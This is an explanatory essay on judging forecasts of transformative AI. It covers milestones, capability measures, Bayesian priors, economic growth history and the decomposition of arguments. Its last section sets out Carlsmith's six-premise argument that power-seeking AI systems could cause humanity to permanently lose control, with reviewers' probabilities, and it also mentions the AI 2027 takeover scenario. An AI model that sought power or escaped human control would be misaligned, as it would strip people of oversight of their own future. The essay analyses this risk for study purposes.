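# How to evaluate bold forecasts of transformative AI

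## What does a forecast of transformative AI claim?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Karnofsky (2016) gave the term this meaning in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Forecasters have since tried to estimate when such AI will arrive, and their answers range from next year to the next century.

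The definition concerns AI's effects, so an AI could meet it without resembling a human mind. An AI could also match people at most paid work, which is roughly what people mean by artificial general intelligence (AGI), and still not meet the definition because companies were slow to use it. The bar is also very high. Coefficient Giving's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* stresses that the term refers to a much larger change than the usual talk of a "4th industrial revolution" suggests.

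Nobody can easily check whether a change is "about as big as the industrial revolution", so forecasters often use a number instead. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy used growth in gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year) of 20–30% a year. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, set the threshold at 30%, about ten times the present rate. Growth at 30% would double the world economy in under three years, compared with about 23 years at 3%. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) requires output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so a rebound from a slump doesn't count. Growth thresholds are easier to check, but they exclude some changes that would transform the world, such as AI taking control away from human institutions while output grows at 3%.

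### Arrival, takeoff and impact

People use "AI timelines" to refer to at least three questions. The first is when an AI with a given ability will first exist, most likely inside the company that built it. The second is how fast AI abilities will grow from then on, which forecasters call takeoff. The third is how soon offices, factories and armies will change as a result.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, publishes separate forecasts for arrival and takeoff. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), one of its members, Eli Lifland, gave even odds that AI would fully automate coding at a leading company by the middle of 2032. Lifland gave a 60% chance that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at virtually all mental work, would follow within three years. Someone could accept either forecast and reject the other. Takeoff lasts months in some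 of the group's simulations and stalls in others until the company gets more computing power.

How long the world takes to change after AGI arrives is a separate question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, points out that productivity gains across American manufacturing lagged the adoption of electricity by two to four decades. But ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, and a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment. So past technologies give no standard delay to add to a predicted arrival date. As the review notes, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

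People can expect large advances in AI without expecting much faster economic growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper by the Forecasting Research Institute and academic co-authors, surveyed economists, AI specialists, forecasters with strong records and members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, but also expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year, against official and private baselines of about 2%. Quoting only the growth figure would make the respondents seem to doubt that AI will advance much.

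### Dates are probability distributions

A forecaster who names a single year nearly always has in mind a spread of probability over many years. In December 2025, Lifland's full forecast for automated coding was a 10% chance by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The median is the date with 50% of the probability before it, which here is mid-2032.

The most likely single year, the mode, comes well before the median when a forecast has a long tail, as Lifland's does. In that forecast, forty percentage points of probability fall in the five years between mid-2027 and mid-2032, an average of eight points a year. The next forty points are spread over more than fifty years, at less than one point a year. A forecaster can therefore call one year the most likely and still expect the event to come later.

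A forecast can also take the form of a detailed scenario. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe AI taking over AI research and going on to far surpass people. They chose to be concrete because claims about the future are so often vague, and they called the result "one of many possible futures". Each added detail could turn out to be wrong, so the whole story is much less likely than the bare claim that such AI arrives in 2027. When they published, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for its arrival, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

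Journalists got this wrong in January 2026, when several newspapers reported that the team had pushed back its date. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the errors. The reporters had compared an old mode with new medians, and some had wrongly implied that the team was once confident of 2027. They had also taken the default display on the project's website, which used Lifland's settings, for the view of Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author. The forecasts had lengthened, by roughly three or four years. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035.

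The date a model produces can differ from the forecaster's own view. For example, two of Lifland's dates for automated coding are in circulation. Lifland's model, run with Lifland's own settings, gave a median of late 2030. Lifland published mid-2032 as a personal view, mostly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model.

### How strong is the claim?

A forecast can be bold about the size of a change, its speed, or how soon it will happen, or bold in the confidence it expresses. It can be bold in one of these ways and cautious in another. Davidson considered an enormous change, a world economy doubling every two to three years, but allowed until 2100 for it to happen and concluded only that it was plausible and far from certain. A claim that AI will certainly automate coding at one company by next summer concerns a much smaller change but is far bolder in its date and confidence.

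Confidence is the easiest of the four to overlook, because even a prediction that sounds cautious is a strong claim if it is made with high confidence. Davidson examined a survey of experts on long-run growth. A bell curve fitted to their answers gave well under a 1% chance of growth reaching 30% a year this century. Taken at face value, that is a very confident claim, but the survey had not asked about such extreme outcomes directly, so the experts may not have meant anything so firm.

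The more exact a forecast's wording, the more the forecaster has to defend. In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic told the White House science office that it expected "powerful AI systems" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities at or above those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. A more exact forecast might be: "There is a 70% chance that by 31 March 2027 some AI company will have a system that matches Nobel laureates on research problems a laureate would spend a month on. To count as a match, specialists judging blind must rate the system's work as highly as the laureate's in at least three of biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering."

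Someone defending Anthropic's sentence could cite exam results as evidence of intellectual ability, but would also have to show that AI can carry out a month-long research project, because the sentence concerns a month of research. "Emerge" could mean a product on sale or an experiment inside a laboratory, and "expect" could mean 51% or 95%. When the predicted date arrives, two people who agree on every fact about current models could still disagree about whether the sentence has come true. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to specify the prediction more precisely for this sort of reason, and reaches a sceptical conclusion about it.

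Unstated conditions make a forecast as hard to interpret as vague terms do. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project's forecasters admitted that they had never settled whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Their supplementary notes implied that the dates did, but some of the team assumed they didn't. Since August 2026, the group's forecasts have assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a reader who expects regulation to slow it would expect later dates.

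### The milestones in current use

The AI Futures Project defines its main milestones by what a company would choose. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an automated coder exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The company may still employ all of those engineers when the milestone is reached.

A superhuman AI researcher is a higher bar. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) place it roughly where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. To reach it, an AI needs both coding skill and what the group calls research taste, the judgement to pick promising directions, choose experiments and learn the right things from them.

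A more advanced milestone is top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and could therefore do all white-collar work. The group defines superintelligence as AI for which the gap between it and the best people is twice the gap between the best people and the median professional. Growth of 30% a year is an economic milestone. It refers to the output of the whole world, including food and buildings, so an impressive model in a laboratory would not count towards it.

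The median forecast dates for these targets differ widely. The survey and Metaculus figures below come from the RAND review; Metaculus is a website that pools its users' forecasts.

| Forecaster | What has to happen | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Unaided machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| Metaculus users, early 2026 | The site's own criteria for AGI, a lower bar than many definitions | about 2033 |
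| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated coder | mid-2032 |
| Lifland, January 2026 | TED-AI | start of 2035 |

The difference between two rows should not be treated as a waiting time. The two survey answers are 69 years apart. Full automation of labour does take longer, because engineers must build the machines and businesses must also adopt them, but Sarma and colleagues list the gap among the survey's framing effects, meaning that the answers depended heavily on how the question was asked. Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI, similarly warned in an earlier review of timeline models that readers should treat any average of the models' dates with extra caution, because the modellers had defined their targets differently.

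Forecasts of different milestones can still be compared to a limited extent when one milestone includes the other. An AI that can take over all of AI research can also do the coding, so it is a mistake, whatever the evidence, to give the superhuman AI researcher a higher probability than the automated coder by the same date.

### How people measure AI capability

Forecasters cannot observe these milestones in advance, so they track measurements that they hope are related to them. The most familiar is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Once models score near the top of a benchmark, it can measure little further progress. For example, on Massive Multitask Language Understanding, a broad knowledge test, the language model GPT-3 scored about 44% in 2020, and by 2024 several models scored above 86%, close to the roughly 90% that human experts score.

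A capabilities index gets around this by combining many benchmarks, easy and hard, into a single score. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic has its own version. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the current ECI at 161 and its growth at 15 points a year. Unlike minutes or dollars, the points have no natural meaning, but they are useful for seeing whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

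The time horizon does have natural units. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, first records how long skilled people take to complete a range of tasks. It then finds the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time or, for a stricter measure, 80% of the time. On the 50% measure, a horizon of two hours means the AI completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The AI may need only minutes to do them. METR found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

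Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train a model. Unlike the other measures, it is an input rather than a result. For leading models, it has grown fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010. Forecasters like it because it depends on chips, money and electricity, which they can count. More compute has tended to produce more capable models, but so have better methods, and companies often keep those secret.

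Forecasters have to argue that a certain score on one of these measures corresponds to a milestone, such as an automated coder, and that argument can be less reliable than the measurement. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wondered whether a time horizon of one month at 80% success would be enough for an automated coder, or whether the right figure was a hundred years. By August 2026, the group doubted that any finite horizon would be enough and gave more weight to estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers.

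### Where forecasters stood in 2026

The RAND review sorts opinion into three camps. Language models drafted the review, and its authors checked and revised the text, finishing early in 2026. One camp, the scaling maximalists, expects present methods, with more computing power and AI's own help in research, to produce AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, belongs to this camp. In January 2026 he predicted that models would match Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years.

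Paradigm shift advocates think deep learning, the method behind today's systems, is a sound foundation but needs new ideas. Some expect those ideas soon and forecast AGI in the 2030s or 2040s, while others forecast it in the 2050s or later. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, argues that language models lack a model of the world and cannot plan. In 2024 he said human-level AI was several years away, "if not a decade", with a real chance that it would take much longer.

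Economic sceptics may well agree with the maximalists on an early date for AGI, but they doubt that offices, regulators and supply chains will change quickly once it exists. They put economic transformation in the 2040s or later. One person can therefore be a maximalist about capability and a sceptic about the economy.

Estimates have moved earlier in all the main kinds of forecast the review covers. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The Metaculus median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Some forecasters have since given much earlier dates. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues said that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development much. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance under 50%, "but not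 so far under".

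## Why should a strong claim need a strong argument?

Many people who hear that a superhuman AI researcher may arrive in 2027 reply that such a large claim needs unusually good evidence. The astronomer Carl Sagan popularized this principle as "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence". Most people accept it but disagree about which claims are extraordinary and how much evidence is enough.

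### From miracles to the singularity

The philosopher David Hume applied the principle to miracles in 1748. He said that someone who hears that a dead man has come back to life should ask whether it is more likely that this happened or that the witness is lying or mistaken. Hume thought error or deceit would always be more likely. His general rule, which *Do extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence?* quotes, was that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence".

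The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace turned this into a calculation in *Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814). He imagined an urn that holds a million balls, only one of them white, and a witness who reports that someone drew the white ball. The witness tells the truth nine times in ten. A true report of a white ball has a probability of 0.9 in a million. A false report has a probability of almost 0.1, because the ball was almost certainly black and the witness lies about a black ball one time in ten. So the chance that the ball was white is only about 1 in 111,000.

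Later versions kept the conclusion without the arithmetic. According to Big Think, the Swiss psychologist Théodore Flournoy wrote in 1899 that the evidence for a claim must be "proportioned to its strangeness", though the line is often attributed to Laplace. The sociologist Marcello Truzzi asked for "extraordinary proof" in the 1970s. According to Skepticblog's *Wonderful Phenomena Demand Wonderful Evidence* (2012), many sources treat Sagan's wording as a paraphrase of Truzzi's.

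The philosopher David Thorstad applied the principle to AI in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), which examines the idea that self-improving AI systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Defenders of this idea usually have in mind growth that is faster than exponential. Under exponential growth the doubling time stays fixed, so an intelligence that doubled every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. Hyperbolic growth is faster because each doubling takes less time than the one before. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

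Thorstad calls these "strong claims" that need "a correspondingly strong argument". He thinks the people making them must give "many excellent reasons" to believe that AI will grow this way. It is not enough to show that such growth is physically possible, that present evidence fails to rule it out, or that a few considerations point towards it. Until someone gives such reasons, he thinks it is appropriate to have a low credence in the claims, meaning to assign them a low probability. An earlier draft, Thorstad (2022), recommended "very low credence".

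Not every bold forecast about AI needs as strong an argument as the one Thorstad disputes, which is that a long period of accelerating growth will lead to a machine that exceeds people by about as much as people exceed mice. The forecast of an automated coder is a far weaker claim. Thorstad also sets aside weaker claims about economic growth, which he considers highly contentious but worth taking seriously.

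### The arithmetic of evidence

In a footnote, Thorstad explains that by an extraordinary claim he means one with a low prior probability. A prior is the credence a person holds before taking a given piece of evidence into account. On this reading the principle follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Probabilities can also be written as odds, so a credence of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. Raising that credence to 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, requires evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 99. The lower the prior, the higher the likelihood ratio needed to reach the same credence.

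| Prior | Ratio needed to reach 50% | Ratio needed to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | 8,991 |
| 1% | 99 | 891 |
| 8% | 11.5 | 103.5 |
| 20% | 4 | 36 |

The formula also shows why physical possibility is such weak evidence for a claim. Suppose someone gives a claim a 1% prior and thinks there is an even chance that the laws of physics forbid it. Proof that the laws allow it would rule out about half of the ways the claim could be false and roughly double the credence, to 2%. Three independent suggestive considerations, each twice as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, have a combined likelihood ratio of 8 and would raise the credence somewhat more, from 1% to about 7.5%.

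An ordinary report can be "extraordinary evidence." In a variant of Laplace's example, the million balls carry different numbers, and the same witness reports that someone drew number 412,907. That draw was exactly as improbable as drawing the white ball, but the report now deserves 90% credence. A liar could have named any of 999,999 wrong numbers, so the witness is about nine million times more likely to report 412,907 if it was drawn than if it wasn't. People rightly believe a newspaper's report of the winning lottery numbers for the same reason.

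A claim can also sound strange without having a low prior. IAI's *Carl Sagan was wrong* gives the example that everyone regularly inhales molecules from Julius Caesar's last breath. This follows from the volume of the atmosphere and some textbook chemistry. So a reader who finds a forecast outlandish should ask how probable it was before the evidence came in, and why.

### Evidence that overlaps

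Forecasters rarely have one piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99. They combine several weaker ones, which is easy to do wrongly. Suppose a capabilities index has risen quickly, and this is 11 times as probable if AGI is near as it is if AGI is not. Suppose also that a survey finds that AI researchers expect AGI soon, which taken alone has a ratio of 9. Multiplying the two ratios gives 99, which would raise a 1% prior to 50%.

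That multiplication is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent, both when the claim is true and when it is false. If the researchers formed their opinions by looking at the index, anyone who had seen the index could have predicted much of the survey result. The second ratio must then be calculated given the index, and it might be only 1.5. The combined ratio would fall to 16.5 and the credence to 14%. If the researchers only repeated what the index shows, the second ratio is 1 and the survey doesn't change the credence.

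Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, suspect this kind of double counting in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom rejected the older argument that technology as a whole grows exponentially towards a singularity, and relied on surveys of experts instead. But that argument was widespread among the experts surveyed, so Fisher and Severini think it probably shaped the answers. They add that people who already take AGI seriously are more likely to answer a survey about it. They do not measure how much the old argument influenced the answers, so their point is a reason to give the surveys less weight, not to ignore them.

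In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, who then co-ran the funder Open Philanthropy, looked at the burden of proof from four main angles and disclosed that the reports behind three of them came from Open Philanthropy. A shared employer does not by itself make the evidence overlap. But two of the reports concern economic growth and draw on the same estimates of world output over thousands of years, so a reader should count that history only once.

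### Where the prior comes from

Thorstad argues that the prior for a singularity is low but does not put a number on it. Karnofsky suggests that people who call a claim "too wild" usually have in mind a simple way of looking at it that makes it seem very unlikely. For example, a very large number of founders say their startup will be the next Google, and nearly all of them will be wrong. A group of comparable cases is called a reference class, and the share of its members that succeed can serve as a prior.

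Choosing a prior is difficult because every claim belongs to many reference classes. Karnofsky wanted to defend a 15–30% chance that this is the most important century in history. If humanity's past and future together span 1,000 to 100,000 centuries, and each is equally likely to be the most important, the prior lies between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Karnofsky argued that a century with digital computers and rapid economic growth is not typical, and settled on roughly 1 in 1,000 before looking at the details of AI. By his own account, other evidence still had to raise that probability about a hundredfold.

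The most careful attempt to find a prior for AGI is *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), by Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person learns only how much effort has gone into the field and whether AGI exists yet. Davidson asks what probability they should give to AGI by the end of 2036.

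Davidson starts from Laplace's rule for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. After n years of research without AGI, the rule gives a 1/(n + 2) chance of achieving it in the next year. By 2020 there had been 64 such years, so the chance for the next year was 1 in 66, and the chance of AGI by 2036 was 20%. But the rule would also have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research, and 91% within ten years. Davidson considers this absurd, since ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed in their first year.

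The remedy is to choose the first year's chance of success by looking at comparable projects. If that chance is 1/N, then in Davidson's basic version the chance of success in the next year, after n failures, is 1/(N + n). The chance of success at some point in the next m years is

m / (N + n + m − 1)

With N = 300, n = 64 and m = 16, this gives 16/379, or about 4%. The formula also implies even odds of success within the first N − 1 years, so choosing N = 300 means that a well-informed person in 1956 would have given AGI about even odds of arriving within three centuries.

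Davidson took estimates of N from several reference classes. The probabilities below follow from the formula.

| Reference class | Chance in the first year | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology that a scientific field is trying to build: optimistic estimate | 1/50 | 12% |
| The same class: conservative estimate | 1/300 | 4% |
| The same class: lower bound | 1/3,000 | 0.5% |
| Technology that transforms work and society | under 1/130 | under 8% |
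| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | about 6% |

Davidson considered ambitious technologies the most relevant reference class, but it gives a probability anywhere from 0.5% to 12%, depending on how one reads the history. Someone who starts at 12% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 7 to reach even odds, while someone who starts at 0.5% needs about 190. The two could agree about every benchmark and experiment and still disagree about whether AGI is likely. Other choices matter much less. With N at 300, counting from 2000 instead of 1956 raises the result only from 4.2% to 4.8%.

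Measuring effort in researchers or computing power instead of years raises Davidson's estimates of the chance of AGI, because both were growing quickly and the coming years would add a lot compared with all the effort so far. The central estimate combines all three measures and allows a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible. It gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other settings Davidson found plausible gave between 1% and 18% by 2036.

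A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the method, called the method useless, arguing that AI research never had a clear-cut "first trial". This is a fair criticism of the terminology but a weaker one of the method. Davidson notes that each setting amounts to a probability distribution over the total effort AGI will take, and a person can judge that distribution directly without believing in separate trials.

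It is hard to choose a prior without being influenced by hindsight. In the discussion of *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, a reader suspected Davidson of counting the decades of failure twice, once in the formula and once in judging AGI to be a hard problem. Davidson replied that AGI would have looked highly ambitious in 1956 too, but accepted that hindsight might have made his chosen range too cautious. He also calculated that ruling out AGI until the end of 2028 would lower his 8% estimate to about 4%.

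By design, all these figures exclude evidence about what AI systems can do. Someone who starts from 8% in 2026 still has to update on every advance since AI research began, and Davidson never offered the number as a final forecast.

### Has growth always sped up?

One common argument for a very low prior is that the world doesn't change that fast. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for about two centuries, so growth of 30% a year would be a sharp break with experience. Karnofsky replies that two centuries is too short a period. Growth has accelerated over the past ten thousand years, so further acceleration would continue that pattern.

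The main evidence for this reply is *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) by David Roodman, another Open Philanthropy researcher. Roodman fitted a model to estimates of gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In the model, growth tends to speed up as the economy gets larger, but is subject to random shocks. Projected forward from 2019, the model predicts infinite output, with a median date of 2047.

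Growth might accelerate because technology makes a society richer, which lets it invest more in technology. Roodman illustrates this with a simple example. An economy begins with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double every input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four units. People now have four times as much to invest, which triples every input in the next generation and multiplies output by nine, to 36 units.

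Infinite output is impossible, and Roodman does not predict it. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable over the long run and could shoot up or collapse. He also reports where the model fits badly. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the paths the model generated from earlier data, and growth since 1990 has been slower and steadier than the model predicts. Under the model, the chance that growth never explodes is 1 in 10^69, but that figure shouldn't be taken literally because it assumes the model has the right structure.

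An older projection of this kind has already failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and predicted, evidently as a joke, that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. Thorstad uses the case to show that something can accelerate for a long time and then level off.

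The ancient data are another weakness. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Garfinkel found that the best-known population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE seem to come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Growth rose around the Industrial Revolution, but Garfinkel found almost no evidence that this continued a long-standing trend. A single jump in growth fits the evidence at least as well. One commenter replied that the jump theory needs more adjustable parameters and is a rather poor fit for the period since 1500, where the data are best. The commenter accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 may be too noisy to show any acceleration.

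If growth did come in jumps, another jump could follow. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* cites a 2000 paper in which the economist Robin Hanson treats history as a series of growth modes, each much faster than the last. If the pattern held, the economy could double every two weeks in the next mode. But the pattern has only two transitions, to farming and to industry, and the Cold Takes post says there is no very strong reason to expect the series to continue regularly.

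The most important answer is that growth accelerated for a reason that no longer holds. For most of history, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. That link broke when richer families began having fewer children. Davidson reports in his study of explosive growth that income per person in the leading economies has since grown at a constant rate for 150 years. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, he finds both the earlier acceleration and the later steady growth consistent with the most plausible growth models, in which growth accelerates only while extra output produces extra people.

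AI could restore the link if extra output could buy extra artificial workers and researchers. The history therefore supports the claim that if AI can replace people at producing goods and ideas, much faster growth would not be very surprising. It is not evidence that AI will be able to do so soon. Even Karnofsky said that recent steady growth made him especially sceptical of forecasts of transformative AI by 2036 or earlier.

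The reply still reduces the burden of proof for anyone unsure which period of history to use. Suppose someone thinks that steady growth implies a 1% chance of explosive growth this century and that long-run acceleration implies 20%, and gives the two views equal weight. Their prior is then 10.5%, and the likelihood ratio needed to reach even odds falls from 99 to about 8.5. To keep their prior near 1%, they would have to be nearly certain that the longer history is irrelevant.

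### Low credences are strong claims too

Giving a forecast a probability of 1% or less is also a strong claim that needs support, since it implies odds of at least 99 to 1 against. Under Davidson's basic formula, a sceptic who relies only on the record of failure and gives AGI a 1% chance by 2036 must assume that, in 1956, it looked as likely as not to take about 1,500 years. Davidson concludes that the lack of AGI so far cannot by itself justify a figure below about 5%. A lower figure also requires a belief, held before the research began, that the problem was extraordinarily hard.

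A sceptic can also use evidence to lower the probability of AGI by 2036 from Davidson's central estimate of 8% to 1%. That evidence would have to be about 8.6 times more probable if AGI is not coming by then than if it is. A known obstacle that present methods cannot overcome might be enough, but a general feeling that people exaggerate about technology probably wouldn't be.

Sceptics who assume that growth will soon flatten need evidence as much as forecasters who assume it will continue. Fisher and Severini describe how Theodore Modis, a critic of the singularity idea, fitted an S-shaped curve to internet adoption in the early 2000s and expected it to level off at around 72%. He offered the figure only as an illustration, but adoption in the United States had reached about 92% by the time Fisher and Severini wrote.

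A low credence is bolder when it rules out more possibilities. A person can safely give less than 1% to AGI arriving in one particular week, because it could arrive in so many other weeks. Giving less than 1% to every route to AGI over several decades is much bolder. At the other extreme, Fisher and Severini find that people who call the transformation inevitable bear the heaviest burden. Someone who starts at even odds still needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99 to reach a credence of 99%.

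### Believing and acting

A person can have good reason to prepare for a forecast event without believing the forecast. Homeowners buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. Suppose a precaution costs C and would certainly prevent a loss of L. If the probability of the loss is p, the precaution saves p × L on average, so it is worth taking when p is greater than C/L.

A precaution that costs $10 million and prevents a loss of $10 billion is worth its cost if the probability of the loss is above 0.1%. If it works only one time in four, the threshold rises to 0.4%. A precaution against the same loss that costs $2 billion and always works needs a probability above 20%. Two people who put the risk at 2% and 40% should both support the $10 million precaution, and their disagreement matters only for the $2 billion one.

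The probability in this rule is the probability of the loss, which is lower than the probability that the AI arrives, since it may arrive and do no harm. The cost, C, has to include the value of whatever the precaution prevents people from doing. Thorstad writes that the singularity hypothesis helped to move charitable giving from global health to preventing an AI catastrophe, so C should include the benefits that the health programmes would have brought.

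The rule becomes unreliable when the possible loss is enormous. If L is the end of humanity, C/L is close to zero, and almost any precaution seems worthwhile at almost any probability. But people cannot reliably tell a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-a-billion chance, and the precaution may carry a small chance of disaster. Fisher and Severini point out that belief in transformative AI creates pressure to build it first. A government that responded to the forecast by racing its rivals could make a catastrophe more likely.

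## How is a forecast broken into the premises it needs?

A forecast of transformative AI usually depends on several things all happening. For example, researchers have to solve certain problems, and companies have to be able to afford the result. Breaking the forecast into these premises, or decomposing it, lets a reader check the evidence for each one separately. It also helps two people who disagree about the overall forecast find which premise they disagree about.

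### From a conclusion to a list of premises

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders recount in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023).

To decompose this forecast, first state the conclusion with a date: "By the end of 2026, hospitals will not need newly trained radiologists." Then list what must be true for that to happen:

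1. AI reads test scans at least as accurately as radiologists do.
2. It does as well on scans from hospitals that supplied none of its training data.
3. It can also do the rest of a radiologist's job.

Next, check that the premises together imply the conclusion. Assume that they are all true and look for a way the conclusion could still be false. Here that is easy, because regulators might insist that a doctor check every scan, or hospitals might take twenty years to buy the software. So the argument needs two more premises, which Hinton left unstated:

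4. Regulators let the AI work without a radiologist.
5. Hospitals adopt it by 2026.

Hinton argued that a neural network would get far more experience than any person, which mainly supports the first premise. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders quote Kevin Fischer, who developed AI for radiology, on what went wrong. Most of Fischer's points concern the other premises: software that works in one hospital may fail in the next, radiologists spend much of their time discussing findings with other doctors, and health care is very slow to accept anything that might harm patients. By 2023 American regulators had approved about 200 algorithms, but radiologists used them as tools, and radiologists were in short supply worldwide.

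The last step is to give each premise a probability, assuming that the earlier ones are true. The rule for combining these conditional probabilities is the chain rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Suppose someone in 2016 gave the five premises 90%, 70%, 40%, 50% and 50%. The product is about 6%. The fourth number is the chance that regulators let AI work alone, given that it already does the whole job in many hospitals as well as a radiologist. It should be higher than the chance without that condition. The chain rule gives the same product in any order, so a forecaster can choose the order that makes each question easiest to imagine.

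The product is the probability that all the premises are true. The conclusion could also come true another way, for example if a new blood test replaced most scans. If the chance of that is 2% when at least one premise is false, it adds almost two percentage points, for a total of about 8%.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known decomposition of this kind concerns the risk from AI. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that by 2070 humanity will permanently lose control of its future to AI systems that seek power. The argument concerns systems that outperform the best people at tasks that confer power, such as science or military strategy. They also make plans, and they understand what power would let them do. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true:

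1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems: 65%.
2. There are strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use: 40%.
4. Some of them seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
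6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces how good the future can be: 95%.

The running total falls from 65% to 52%, 21%, 14% and then 5%, and it stays at about 5% after the last premise. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. Low and high estimates for the premises gave totals from about 1% to 40%, and Carlsmith's central figure varied between 1% and 10% from day to day. In May 2022 Carlsmith revised the total to above 10%.

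Carlsmith's employer, Open Philanthropy, paid for reviews of the argument, which Carlsmith collected in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. It also paid for forecasts by superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith 2023) reports their answers. The table gives the superforecasters' medians and the answers of four reviewers whose other work was mentioned earlier: Thorstad, Garfinkel, Lifland and Kokotajlo. The last column gives the overall probability each stated, which need not equal the product of the probabilities for the premises.

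| Forecaster | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product | Total given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
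| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |

Thorstad and Kokotajlo gave almost the same answer to the first premise, about how soon powerful AI will arrive, at 75% and 77%. Their answers to the third, about how hard it is to build such systems safely, differ by a factor of 750. The totals alone don't show which premises they disagree about. More evidence about the pace of AI progress would do little to reduce their disagreement.

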